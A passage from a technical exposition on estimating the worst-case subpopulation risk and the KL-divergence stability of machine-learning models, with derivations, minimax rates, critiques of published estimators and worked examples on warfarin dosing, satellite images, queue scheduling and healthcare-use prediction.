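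They also ran a simulation with a linear classifier and five normally distributed inputs. The first input served as Z, and the rule linking inputs to labels reversed for the 5% of cases where it was highest. They used boosted decision trees to fit the conditional risk and set α to 0.3. As the sample size grew from 1,000 to 256,000, the average estimate over 40 repetitions at each size approached the true value of 0.647. This supports convergence in an easy case with one attribute, but does not test whether the confidence intervals contain W_α as often as they should.

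### Bounds for a finite sample

The central limit theorem describes what happens as n grows, without indicating how large n must be. Li and colleagues also derive bounds that hold at any sample size. For a loss between 0 and 1, the error of the estimate from one fold is, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, no more than

(C/α) [√r + √(K log(2/δ)/n)] + (2/α) ‖μ̄ − μ‖.

C is an unspecified constant, and r measures how hard it is to fit a function from the chosen class. For a class of VC dimension v (a measure of its flexibility), r is of order (v/n) log(n/v). The last term is the typical distance between the true conditional risk and μ̄, the best approximation within the class. A richer class reduces this distance but increases r.

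For deep networks, r is usually too large for the bound to be useful. A second bound replaces it with the measured out-of-sample error of μ̂ relative to the best function in the class. The tester can limit this difference using the data, but the sampling term becomes

(2C/α) (2K log(2/δ)/n)^(1/4).

Because of the fourth root, this term shrinks slowly as the number of cases grows. Even if C were 1, bringing it below 0.1 at α = 0.20 with five folds and 95% confidence would take almost five billion cases. Li and colleagues present the result as a way to build valid upper confidence bounds for networks of any size. In practice, the bound mainly describes how the error scales, and only the central limit theorem gives intervals narrow enough to use.

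The factor 1/α is the largest weight that a case can have. If μ̂ is 5 points too low in B's hard groups and correct elsewhere, its average error is 1 point, but the plug-in estimate for the worst fifth is off by the full 5 points. The bounds limit the errors of the plug-in part and the correction separately and add them, so they do not reflect the benefit of the correction. The approximation term therefore has a factor of 2/α, compared with 1/α in Li and colleagues' conference version.

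Both results are upper bounds on the error of one estimator. Its actual error may be smaller, and another estimator may do better. Related work suggests that the 1/α factor is too pessimistic for sampling error. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) study the setting where Z is the entire case, so the loss itself plays the role of μ and needs no fitting. For a fixed model with a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the plug-in estimate is too low on average, by at most an amount of order 1/√(αn). It is too low because minimising over η on the sample exploits chance features of the data. This bound depends on α in the same way as the standard errors above.

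### Is the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues debiased?

Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a similar estimator at about the same time. It also allows the tester to hold the distribution of some variables fixed, but the dispute concerns a point that arises without this feature. In the simplest case, the estimator fits both μ̂ and the cut-off η̂ on the other folds and then computes the average over the held-out fold of

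η̂ + (1/α)(μ̂ − η̂)₊ + (1/α) 1{μ̂ ≥ η̂}(R − μ̂),

where 1{μ̂ ≥ η̂} is 1 for the selected cases and 0 for the others. The method of Li and colleagues instead minimises over η on the held-out fold. They argue that treating the cut-off as a second fitted quantity requires a correction for errors in it as well. In their view the estimator lacks this correction and does not appear debiased, and the theorem that gives its large-sample distribution is wrong.

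The claim can be checked by differentiating. An estimator is debiased if small errors in the fitted quantities have no first-order effect on its expected value. Moving μ away from its true value in the direction of a function g, with the cut-off η held at its true value, changes the second term of the formula at the rate (1/α) E[1{μ ≥ η} g] and the third at the same rate with the opposite sign. It also alters which cases the estimator selects, but this has no first-order effect because R − μ averages zero at every value of Z. The derivative in μ is therefore zero.

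For the cut-off, the first term contributes 1 and the second contributes −P(μ ≥ η)/α. The third again has no first-order effect. The derivative is

1 − P(μ ≥ η)/α,

which is zero because the cut-off leaves exactly a share α of the population above it. No further correction is needed: η minimises the dual formula, and a small step away from the minimum of a smooth function barely changes its value.

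A numerical check confirms this for the model with risk spread between 0 and 20%, where the correct cut-off for the worst fifth is 16%. With the correct μ, the expected estimate is 18.125% at a cut-off of 15% and about 18.03% at 15.5%. The true value is 18%, so halving the error in the cut-off divides the bias by four.

The main criticism therefore fails when conditional risk has a density at the cut-off, which both groups assume. A smaller criticism stands, because Subbaswamy and colleagues' proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivative of a function defined by an optimisation, and their formula contains no optimisation. The derivative is still zero for the reason given above, and ordinary differentiation is enough to show it. Their estimator also has a second-order error from η̂ that minimising on the held-out fold avoids. They account for this by assuming that the error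 in the cut-off shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), and Li and colleagues assume the same for q̂.

When groups tie at the cut-off, the criticism is correct, but it applies to both estimators. For model B at α = 0.40, all the easy groups lie at the cut-off of 5%, so P(μ ≥ η)/α is 2.5 instead of 1. With a cut-off of 4%, the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues returns 16.5% instead of 15%, and halving the error in the cut-off only halves the bias. With the estimator of Li and colleagues, if μ̂ is 2 points too high everywhere, every case counts as selected, the correction is 2.5 times too large, and the estimate is 12% instead of 15%.

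Fitted risks are often tied when the attributes are categorical. Subbaswamy and colleagues break the ties by adding a random number between 0 and ε to each fitted risk, which changes the estimand by at most ε. In a hospital study they set ε to 0.00001. Noise this small hardly changes the estimand, but the second-order argument applies only when the error in the cut-off is much smaller than ε. When there are just a few groups, it is simpler to estimate each group's error rate and include only the fraction of the tied groups needed to reach the required share exactly.

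### How accurate any estimate of the worst case can be

Le Cam's two-point method gives a lower bound on the error in estimating W_α. Suppose the model's error rate is either 50% or 50% + δ on a known share α of the population, and the model makes no errors on the rest. Only about αn of the n graded cases help to distinguish the two rates. At δ = 1/(2√(αn)), every test is wrong at least a quarter of the time under one of the rates, so every estimator misses W_α by at least δ/2 = 1/(4√(αn)) with at least that probability under one of them. For 2,000 cases, this error is 1.25 percentage points at α = 0.20 and 2.5 points at α = 0.05.

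When the conditions of the central limit theorem hold, the corrected estimate has an error of the same order, 1/√(αn). The rate in n therefore cannot improve, and the error must grow at least as fast as 1/√α. It is harder to determine how fast any estimator can converge when μ is too rough to satisfy those conditions, and the answer does not follow from the upper bounds of Li and colleagues.

The worst-case risk over other sets of shifts can be much harder to estimate. Li and colleagues show that, when no single point has positive probability under P, any worst-case risk that depends only on the distribution of the conditional risk is the largest of some set of weighted averages of W_α over different values of α. If those averages can put weight on very small values of α, the worst-case risk may depend on points that the sample is unlikely to contain.

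Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove rates for sets of shifts limited by a divergence E_P[f(w)]. The rate depends on how fast f grows. If f(w) grows like w^k for large w, with k greater than 1, and k* stands for k/(k − 1), the rate is

n^(−1/max(k*, 2)),

apart from a logarithmic factor. For the Pearson divergence, k and k* are both 2 and the rate is parametric. For k = 1.5 it is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many cases. As k approaches 1, the penalty on large weights becomes weaker and the exponent goes to zero.

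These rates describe how far the worst-case risk of a model trained on n cases exceeds that of the best model in its class. Duchi and Namkoong prove lower bounds that match them up to logarithmic factors. These training bounds do not automatically apply to evaluating a fixed model, because evaluation does not require searching for a good model.

Here, though, a two-point argument gives the same exponents for evaluation. It compares a model that never errs with one that errs with probability 1/n on each case, when the shift can reweight individual cases freely. With n graded cases, the second model makes no errors about 37% of the time, so its results match those of the first. The perfect model's worst-case risk is zero. The other model's is of order n^(−1/k*), because a small divergence can make a very rare error much more common. Combined with the usual n^(−1/2) bound, this gives the exponent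 above.

The table shows how large the gap between the two models can be. The divergence radius is 0.5, using Duchi and Namkoong's scaling, in which the Pearson divergence is half the average of (w − 1)².

| Limit on the shift | Lower bound on the error of any evaluation | Worst-case error rate if the model errs once in 1,000 cases | Worst-case error rate if it errs once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
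| Subpopulation share of at least 20% | order n^(−1/2) | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Pearson divergence (k = 2) | order n^(−1/2) | 3.3% | 0.10% |
| k = 1.5 | order n^(−1/3) | 6.0% | 0.53% |
| KL divergence (k = 1) | order 1/log n | 12.8% | 5.1% |

With the KL divergence, a model that makes no errors on a thousand cases could still have a worst-case error rate of almost 13%, and one that makes none on a million could still have a rate of 5%. Duchi and Namkoong's finite-sample results do not cover this divergence, because they require k > 1. The slow estimation rates come from nearly perfect models. If the class includes only models that err on at least 1% of cases, the worst-case error rate changes smoothly with the ordinary one, and the estimation rate is parametric again.

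Levy and colleagues also give lower bounds for training, but they count gradient evaluations instead of graded cases. Each gradient evaluation calculates how the loss on one case changes with the model's parameters. For convex losses, training a model to within ε of the best worst-case subpopulation risk takes on the order of 1/(αε²) gradient evaluations, which they prove is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For shifts within a Pearson radius ρ, their method takes on the order of ρ/ε³, while the best lower bound they list is on the order of ρ/ε². Their analysis therefore leaves the exponent of ε open for that problem. These bounds don't give the number of labels needed to evaluate a model.

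Training is also much harder than evaluation when the shift affects only Z. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, train models to minimise the risk on the worst subpopulation of a given size. Li and colleagues describe the rate for this method as n^(−1/d) for d attributes. At that rate, halving the error with ten attributes would take about a thousand times as many cases. Halving the error in evaluation would take only four times as many if its conditions hold, because the tester uses the fitted risk only to rank cases for one fixed model.

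### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues applied the method to two prediction problems. The first was to predict the best dose of warfarin, which can differ tenfold between patients, using records of 4,788 patients who took the drug. Earlier research had found that a linear model predicted the dose at least as accurately on average as more complex models. Li and colleagues asked whether this also held for the worst subpopulations.

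They compared linear regression, ridge regression, boosted trees and a random forest by their squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. All recorded features, including genetic markers and medical history, served as core attributes. The four models had similar worst-case losses at every subpopulation size from the whole population down to 5%. But on the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average.

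The result supports choosing the simple model, but it does not show that any of the four is safe for every patient. If the loss on 5% of patients were six times the average, they would account for 30% of the total loss. The estimate for that 5% is based on about 240 patients. The error bars show variation across 50 random runs of the procedure on the same records, so they may not reflect the uncertainty from having only this sample of patients.

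Held-out losses are especially important with so many attributes. If prediction errors were normally distributed with the same variance for every patient, the largest 5% of squared errors would average about 5.6 times the overall mean. A fitted risk that memorised those errors could therefore produce a ratio close to six even if no subpopulation were vulnerable.

The second problem was to assign satellite images to 62 categories of land use. Li and colleagues compared four models. Three were pretrained on the ImageNet photographs. Two of these were DenseNets, one with ordinary training and one with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises features whose relation to the label varies between settings, and the third was a DPN-68. The fourth model was a version of CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. All four were about 60% accurate on 11,483 validation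 images from 2003 to 2013.

The method used only these validation images. It took attributes such as region and cloud cover as Z and used the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. DenseNet with IRM had a lower average loss than CLIP, but CLIP had a lower worst-case subpopulation risk, by a margin that grew as the subpopulation's share became smaller. Li and colleagues then compared the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

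| Model | Accuracy and loss, 2003–2013 | Accuracy and loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy and loss, Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61%, 2.78 | 56%, 2.84 | 38%, 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61%, 2.78 | 53%, 3.50 | 33%, 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59%, 2.44 | 51%, 2.94 | 31%, 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61%, 2.75 | 53%, 3.55 | 31%, 5.61 |

CLIP had the highest accuracy and the lowest loss on the later images, both overall and in Africa, where every model did worst. The worst-case estimate had thus identified the best of the four models without any later data. But this is only one correct choice among four models, under one shift. Li and colleagues first used CLIP as an example in 2021 because other researchers had already found it unusually robust. Its advantage on the later images was also much larger in loss than in accuracy. In Africa, its loss was 43% lower than ordinary DenseNet's,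 but its accuracy was only 5 points higher.

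## Stability as the smallest shift that breaks a performance threshold

If a tester can name an unacceptable loss y but not a subpopulation share α, they can use the stability I_y, which is the smallest KL divergence from P at which the expected loss reaches y. Namkoong and colleagues credit the measure to earlier work by Lemaître, Bachoc and their co-authors.

Finding this shift was easy for model B because it only required choosing how to divide the population between hard and easy groups. When the loss can take any value, the search is over every possible distribution, but a classical formula reduces it to a search over one number.

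### The dual formula

Take any number λ ≥ 0 and multiply the weight of each case by exp(λR), so that costly cases become more common. After rescaling, this gives a tilted distribution Q_λ with likelihood ratio

w_λ = exp(λR) / E_P[exp(λR)].

The likelihood ratio of any other shift Q relative to P is its ratio relative to Q_λ multiplied by w_λ. Taking logarithms and averaging over Q gives

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q_λ) + λE_Q[R] − log E_P[exp(λR)].

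The first term on the right is never negative. If Q is damaging enough, E_Q[R] is at least y, so

D(Q‖P) ≥ λy − log E_P[exp(λR)].

This holds for every λ ≥ 0 and every damaging Q. The two sides are equal when Q is Q_λ itself and its average loss is exactly y. The smallest damaging shift is therefore the tilted distribution that just reaches the threshold, and

I_y = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − log E_P[exp(λR)] }.

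Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan published this formula in 1976. It holds even when no tilted distribution reaches y exactly, though there may then be no smallest shift.

For model B at a threshold of 15%, with the conditional risk as the loss, the right value of λ is about 6.93. The hard groups have an error rate 0.20 higher than the easy ones, so the tilt multiplies their relative weight by exp(0.20 × 6.93) ≈ 4 and raises their share from 20% to 50%. The formula gives 6.93 × 0.15 − log 2.263 ≈ 0.223, as before.

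A loss without an upper limit shows more of what tilting does. Suppose that the cost of a model's mistakes follows an exponential distribution with rate σ = 1, so that the average cost is 1 (in thousands of dollars, say) and the share of costs above t is exp(−t). Then E_P[exp(λR)] = 1/(1 − λ) for λ below 1. Setting the derivative of λy + log(1 − λ) to zero gives λ = 1 − 1/y, and

I_y = y − 1 − log y.

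Stability is 0.307 at y = 2 and 1.614 at y = 4. In both cases the tilted distribution is again exponential, with mean y.

| Population | Average cost | KL divergence from P | exp(−KL) | Share of costs above 5 | Weight on a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7% | 1 |
| Tilted to reach y = 2 | 2 | 0.307 | 0.74 | 8.2% | 74 |
| Tilted to reach y = 4 | 4 | 1.614 | 0.20 | 29% | 452 |

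Worst-case subpopulations give every selected case the same weight, but tilting puts no upper limit on how much weight a case can get. For example, at y = 4, a cost of 10 becomes 452 times as common.

If the loss instead follows a normal distribution, stability is half the squared number of standard deviations between the average and the threshold. A threshold two standard deviations above the average therefore gives a stability of 2. For the exponentially distributed loss, whose standard deviation is 1, a threshold at the same distance is 3, and stability is only 0.90 because the longer tail contains more high-loss cases to reweight.

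### Estimating stability from a sample

The plug-in estimator replaces the expectation in the dual formula with a sample average:

Î_n = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − log[(1/n) Σ exp(λR_i)] }.

The expression in braces is concave in λ. Its slope is y minus the average loss of the tilted sample, so a tester can find the maximum by binary search, raising λ when the tilted average is below y and lowering it when the average is above.

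Suppose the threshold is 2 and the five recorded losses are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5, which average 1. The tilted average is 1.82 at λ = 1 and 2.32 at λ = 2, so the λ that meets the threshold lies between them. The search finds it at about λ = 1.26, where the largest loss carries 70% of the weight and the stability estimate is 0.62. If the losses came from the exponential distribution above, this estimate would be twice the true value. Five cases are far too few, and the estimate depends mostly on one of them.

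Namkoong and colleagues let λ range over all real numbers in the formula. This makes no difference when the sample average is below y. But if the average is above y, the unrestricted search finds a negative λ and returns the size of the smallest shift that would improve the average to y. The correct estimate in that case is zero, because the model already fails without a shift, so a program should restrict λ to values of zero or more.

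### Stability and the chance of a bad average

The same quantity appears in large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how quickly rare events become rarer. Suppose that m independent cases come from P, with no shift at all. For any λ ≥ 0, their total loss can reach my only if exp(λ × total) reaches exp(λmy). Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this by E_P[exp(λR)]^m / exp(λmy), and choosing the best λ gives

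P(average of m losses ≥ y) ≤ exp(−m I_y).

With the exponential cost and a threshold of 2, the bound is 4.6% for ten cases and 0.22% for twenty, while the exact probabilities are 0.50% and 0.018%. The bound is too large by a factor of about ten, but it reproduces most of the decline from ten cases to twenty. By Cramér's theorem, the logarithm of the true probability, divided by m, approaches −I_y as m grows, so I_y is the correct exponent.

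The tilted distribution also describes large samples from P whose average loss happens to be y. Their losses usually look like draws from it, because that is the least improbable way to get such an average.

However, the probability is that of drawing an unlucky sample from an unchanged population P, so it does not measure how likely the population is to change. A recession or a new group of customers does not arise from independent draws from P, and a stability of 1.614 does not make either one unlikely.

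### The s-value and its alarm level

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical findings. Suppose a study finds that a treatment helps on average, or that the slope of a regression line is positive. They look for the smallest shift that brings the parameter θ to zero, at which point the finding disappears, and define

s = sup { exp(−D(Q‖P)) : θ(Q) = 0 }.

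If the parameter is the average of y − R, it reaches zero when the expected loss reaches y, and s = exp(−I_y). A higher s means lower stability. Values near 1 mean that a small shift is enough to bring the expected loss to y, and 0 means that no shift can. For model B at 15%, the s-value is 0.80.

They illustrate the measure with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. A regression gives nearly the same line in each, with a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.00217, although the data look very different when plotted.

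| Data set | Pattern | s-value, any reweighting | s-value, only the distribution of x shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a straight line | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | A smooth curve that rises and then falls | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A straight line with one outlier | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The same x for every point but one | 0 | 0 |

In the second data set, giving more weight to large values of x, where the curve falls, flattens the fitted line. In the fourth, all points but one share the same x, and the remaining point lies above and to the right of them, so the slope stays positive under every reweighting that keeps both values of x.

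The s-value of 0 for the third data set, under any reweighting, appears to be wrong. The outlier is at (13, 12.74) and the next point is at (14, 8.84). Putting half the weight on each of these two points, out of eleven, gives a negative slope at a KL divergence of log(11/2) ≈ 1.70. A milder reweighting must therefore give a slope of exactly zero, so the s-value is above 0.18. Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that their search may find only a local optimum for parameters that are not simple averages, such as slopes. That could explain the error, and it means that a low s-value for a slope is weaker evidence than a high one.

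In an early version of *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating any s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability. This corresponds to a stability of 0.51, or a shift as large as discarding 40% of the population. They justify 0.6 only by their experience, and add that a threshold should generally depend on how much shift to expect. The main text of the 2023 conference version no longer recommends 0.6, and in the examples they call parameters unstable at s-values above 0.85.

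The choice between the two levels affects which results count as unstable. The 2023 version fits a regression that predicts wine quality from eleven chemical measurements, and tests how the pH coefficient responds when the distribution of one measurement shifts. The coefficient is unstable with respect to five of the eleven measurements at a level of 0.85, and would be unstable with respect to ten at 0.6.

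No fixed cutoff can suit every kind of loss. For a normally distributed quantity, the s-value exceeds 0.6 whenever the average is within about one standard deviation of zero, however precisely the study has measured it. Most useful medical treatments have average effects smaller than that, so they would all count as unstable under the 0.6 rule. The result also depends on which shifts the tester allows. At a 44% threshold, the LightGBM classifier of healthcare use fails the rule if any reweighting is allowed (s-value 0.78) but passes if only ten chosen variables can shift (0.53).

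Measuring past shifts would provide a better justification. Suppose that the share of B's hard groups has varied between 15% and 25% over many years. The largest such shift has a KL divergence of about 0.008, so the shift that would push B to its 15% threshold is more than 25 times as large. A tester could reasonably call B stable on this evidence, although its s-value of 0.80 is well above 0.6. Gupta and Rothenhäusler point to work by Devaux and Egami, who derive reference levels from the differences between real survey data sets. Using such levels still requires assuming that future shifts will resemble the recorded ones.

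### Cases that P never produces

KL divergence is infinite when Q contains cases that P cannot produce, so stability does not account for such shifts. A fragile model can therefore look perfectly safe. Model A has infinite stability at a 15% error threshold because it errs on 10% of cases in all ten groups. If a new group on which it errs 40% of the time made up a fifth of the target population, its error rate would be 16%.

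Namkoong and colleagues argue that the restriction matters little in practice, because stability depends only on the distribution of the loss, which often has a long continuous range. This is partly right. A classifier tested on photographs may produce losses on cartoons that fall within the same range, and the divergence between the two loss distributions is then finite, even though the two sets of images do not overlap. If that divergence is below I_y, the expected loss on cartoons is below y. But measuring the divergence requires labelled cartoons, and a tester with a random sample of those can average their losses directly. The argument also does not apply to model A, whose conditional risk under P has only one value.

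Measuring shifts by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement needed to turn the old losses into the new ones, also allows new losses. Namkoong and colleagues derive a dual formula for this version too. If movement is measured by squared distance, the smallest shift that reaches the threshold raises every loss by the same amount, and stability becomes (y − E_P[R])². That depends only on the average loss, so B would look more stable than A at a threshold of 15%, and the measure would add nothing to an ordinary test.

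### Losses with heavy tails

Some losses, such as insurance claims, have tails heavier than exponential, meaning that very large losses become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. For these losses, E_P[exp(λR)] is infinite for every positive λ, so the supremum in the dual formula is attained at λ = 0 and stability is zero at every threshold.

A short argument shows why. Let m be the average loss and p_t the probability of a loss above t. Build a new population by taking a small share ε from the cases with losses above t and the rest from P. Its expected loss is at least (1 − ε)m + εt, which reaches y when ε = (y − m)/(t − m). Restricting P to losses above t has a divergence of log(1/p_t), and because KL divergence is convex, the mixture has a divergence of at most ε times that. Therefore

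I_y ≤ (y − m) × log(1/p_t) / (t − m).

With an exponential tail, log(1/p_t) grows in proportion to t, and the bound levels off above zero. With a heavier tail, log(1/p_t) grows more slowly than t, so the bound falls to zero as t increases. Adding a tiny share of enormous losses can then raise the average while barely changing the population in KL divergence.

Suppose the probability of a loss above t is 1/t³ for t above 1, so the average loss is 1.5, and the threshold is 3. The bound falls from 0.21 at t = 100 to 0.004 at t = 10,000, and the true stability is zero.

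The plug-in estimator nevertheless returns a positive number whenever the sample average is below y, because every finite sample has a largest loss. The stability of the same distribution, cut off near the largest loss in a typical sample, gives a rough idea of the estimate's size. The cut-off is around 10 for 1,000 cases, which gives a stability of about 0.70, and around 100 for a million cases, which gives about 0.14. The estimates shrink towards zero as the sample grows, but a tester with one sample would see only one positive estimate.

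Capping the loss at a fixed maximum makes the estimand positive again, but its value then depends on the cap, as these two figures show. Losses with a natural limit, such as error rates, do not have this problem.

### Thresholds above the largest observed loss

If y is larger than every loss in the sample, no reweighting of the sample can raise the average loss to y. The expression in the plug-in formula then grows without bound as λ increases, so the estimate is infinite. This may be correct, as it is for model B at thresholds above 25%, which no change in group sizes can reach, but it may also be an accident of the sample. For the exponential cost, the true stability at a threshold of 4 is 1.614, but about 40% of samples of 50 cases contain no cost above 4 and so give an infinite estimate.

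Estimates just below this point are also unreliable. Moving all the weight to the largest of n losses gives a KL divergence of log n, so every finite estimate is at most log n, or 6.8 with 900 cases. At a threshold of 12, the true stability of the exponentially distributed loss is 8.5, so no sample of that size could give the correct value. A tester who gets an infinite estimate for an unbounded loss should report that the threshold exceeds every observed loss.

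### Scheduling policies for a queue

Namkoong and colleagues first tested stability on a simulated queue. One server handles three types of job, and each job incurs a cost proportional to the square of the time it spends in the system. The loss R is the total cost of one simulated run. They compared three policies over 100,000 runs each:

- The generalized c-μ rule serves the job for which the current rate of increase in cost, multiplied by the speed of service, is highest. It needs no information about future arrivals.
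- A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns a policy by trial and error in the simulator.
- First-in-first-out (FIFO) serves jobs in order of arrival.

They set the threshold at 3,720.66, about twice the DQN's average cost. The 2024 revision kept this threshold but reports different results.

| Policy | Average cost, 2022 | Stability, 2022 | Average cost, 2024 | Stability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
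| c-μ rule | 1,904 | 0.236 | 1,929 | 0.212 |
| DQN | 1,869 | 0.225 | 1,862 | 0.157 |
| FIFO | 2,337 | 0.108 | 2,346 | 0.039 |

In both versions, the DQN has the lowest average cost and the c-μ rule has the highest stability. But in the 2022 version, the c-μ rule's stability is only 0.011 higher than the DQN's, and the DQN's stability fell by 0.068 between versions while its average cost barely changed. The 2022 figures alone would therefore not have been strong evidence that the c-μ rule is more stable than the DQN.

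A heavy tail may partly explain these changes. Waiting times in a queue often have roughly exponential tails, and squaring them makes the tail heavier. The fixed length of each run limits how poor its performance can be, so the true stability need not be zero. The estimate may still depend on a few runs with very poor performance.

Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five shifts: a gradual rise in arrivals, a sudden rise, a gradual slowdown in service, rising arrivals combined with slowing service, and cyclical arrivals. Although the c-μ rule kept using the original service speeds even when these had changed, it was considerably more robust than the DQN, as expected from its higher stability. In the revision, they add that stability is "no panacea" and may reveal little about differences in performance when the real shift does not resemble the worst-case one.

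The revision also compares stability with two worst-case measures, one over subpopulations of a given share and one over a KL ball. The worst-case rankings changed with the chosen share or radius, while the c-μ rule was the most stable policy at every plotted threshold, from 3,000 to 4,000. Namkoong and colleagues present this as an advantage of stability. For the KL ball, however, worst-case loss and stability are inverse functions of each other, so if the ranking changes with the radius, it must also change with the threshold. At a threshold of 1,900, for example, the revised average cost of the c-μ rule already exceeds the threshold, so its stability is zero, while the DQN's is still positive. Fixing the loss threshold instead of the radius therefore helps here only if the operator cares about costs between 3,000 and 4,000.

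### Predicting the use of healthcare

The second experiment compares three classifiers of healthcare use, of which LightGBM had the lowest test error but was the least stable. The data come from people with low incomes in the National Health Interview Survey, a survey of US households. The classifiers use 396 variables to predict whether a person visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. To calculate stability, Namkoong and colleagues fitted another model that estimates each person's probability of misclassification from the ten core variables, and applied the plug-in estimator to these probabilities.

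LightGBM's accuracy fell after 2015, as its low stability had suggested. All three classifiers predicted a doctor's visit when the estimated probability exceeded 0.5, and this cut-off could have caused part of the fall. Namkoong and colleagues therefore also compared AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen person who visited a doctor above one who did not. AUC does not depend on a cut-off, and LightGBM still did worse than the other classifiers. Its predicted probabilities also changed much more than theirs did between 2015 and 2016.

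Logistic regression and the random forest stayed about equally accurate, although their stabilities were 0.965 and 0.709. Pushing logistic regression past the performance threshold takes a shift as large as restricting the population to a 38% subgroup (exp(−KL) = 0.38), compared with a 49% subgroup for the random forest. Both shifts are very large, and the actual changes between 2015 and 2018 may have been too small, or too different from the worst case, to make the models' accuracy differ noticeably.

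In its main analysis, the 2024 revision drops the table of stability values and uses a longer list of core variables. The new list adds variables such as family spending on medical care and months without insurance, but leaves out Medicaid enrolment, employment and retirement. LightGBM remains the least stable model at every threshold plotted. Namkoong and colleagues still concede that stability may be too pessimistic to separate the other two models, but they now say this about the original list, which appears as an alternative. They leave a principled way of choosing the variables to future research.

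LightGBM comes last with both lists, which makes its ranking more credible. But Namkoong and colleagues changed the list after publishing the results for later years, so the revised analysis does not independently predict those results. The experiment covers three models on one survey and gives one successful warning.

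## How accurately stability can be estimated

The stability figures for the queue and the healthcare classifiers are plug-in estimates from a finite number of losses. *Estimating large deviation rate functions* (2015) proves that such estimates converge in probability to the true I_y, called the rate function in probability theory. *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (2014) studies how the convergence depends on the sample size and on λ. Both papers consider a single distribution that stays fixed as the sample grows. A tester doesn't know the distribution, so Namkoong and colleagues derive the minimax rate over a class of distributions.

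### A class of losses with Gamma-like tails

The class is modelled on the Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(a−1) exp(−σx). The rate σ controls how fast the tail decays, and the shape a changes it by a power of x. A shape of 1 gives the exponential distribution. Given a threshold y, a rate σ with σy > 1 and a shape a between 1/2 and 1, the class contains every distribution that meets three conditions:

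1. The loss is never negative, and E_P[exp(σR)] is infinite. This rules out any loss with a maximum, and any loss whose tail is much lighter than exp(−σx).
2. E_P[exp(λR)] is at most σ/(σ − λ) for every λ from 0 up to σ, and the average loss is at most 1/σ. An exponential loss with rate σ reaches both limits exactly, so the tail can be no heavier than that.
3. The value λ* that solves the dual problem is at most σ − a/y. A Gamma loss with shape a reaches this limit, so the condition roughly requires a tail at least as heavy as that one.

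Every Gamma distribution with rate σ and a shape between a and 1 belongs to the class. Requiring non-negative losses is a mild restriction, because adding the same constant to all losses and to the threshold leaves stability unchanged.

Over this class, apart from powers of log n, the minimax error is of order

n^(−min(1/2, a/(σy))).

The exponential distribution has mean 1/σ, so σy is the threshold as a multiple of that mean. The rate is parametric while σy is below 2a and slows as the threshold rises further. The table uses σ = 1 and a = 0.9.

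| Threshold y | Largest possible λ* | Exponent of the error rate | Increase in cases needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 5 times |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 10 times |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1,000 times |

In their 2024 revision, Namkoong and colleagues allow heavier tails, up to those of a Gamma distribution with any fixed shape m, provided σy exceeds m. The exponent stays the same, and only the power of log n in the upper bound grows.

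### Why the rate changes

The exponent follows from how the plug-in estimator uses the data. Because λ* maximises the dual formula, a small error in λ has no first-order effect, and the error in the estimate comes from the average of exp(λ*R). Dividing by the true value of that average gives the weights w of the worst shift, so that

Î_n − I_y ≈ 1 − (1/n) Σ w(R_i).

Estimating stability is thus about as hard as estimating the average weight. If the weights have a finite mean square, the standard error is

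√((E_P[w²] − 1)/n).

The effective sample size for a known target depends on the same mean squared weight, E_P[w²]. For an exponential loss with an average of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, E_P[w²] is 4/3. With 1,000 cases, the stability estimate has a standard error of 0.018, compared with a true stability of 0.095. At a threshold of 2, E_P[w²] becomes infinite, as it did for the document lengths when the target mean reached twice the source mean.

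In general, exp(2λ*R) must have a finite mean, which requires 2λ* < σ. At the largest λ* in the class, σ − a/y, this condition becomes σy < 2a. Beyond that point, exp(λ*R) has a finite mean but infinite variance, and a few extreme losses can dominate the sample average.

For the exponential loss with a threshold of 3, λ* is 2/3, so exp(λ*R) has mean 3 and exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5). The largest of 1,000 values is typically around 1,000^(2/3) = 100, which contributes 0.1 to the average. In about one sample in ten, the largest value contributes more than 0.46. By the same argument, the largest contribution among n cases is of order n^(λ*/σ − 1), which equals n^(−a/(σy)) because λ* = σ − a/y.

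The same exponent determines what share of losses under the worst shift are larger than any the sample is likely to contain. In a sample of n exponential losses, only one exceeds log n on average. Under the shift that raises the average loss to the threshold y, a share n^(−1/y) of losses exceeds log n. With 1,000 cases, this share is 1% for a threshold of 1.5, 10% for 3 and 46% for 9.

Missing these losses usually makes a model look more stable than it is. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of the sample average of exp(λR) is too low on average, which makes the plug-in estimate of stability too high on average. Maximising over λ can only raise the estimate further. This bias is present even at thresholds where the parametric rate holds. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) addresses the same problem for entropic risk, which is log E_P[exp(λR)]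 divided by λ, by resampling from a fitted distribution that allows for extreme cases missing from the data. The usual remedy, resampling the observed data (the bootstrap), still tends to underestimate the risk because the resamples lack those cases too.
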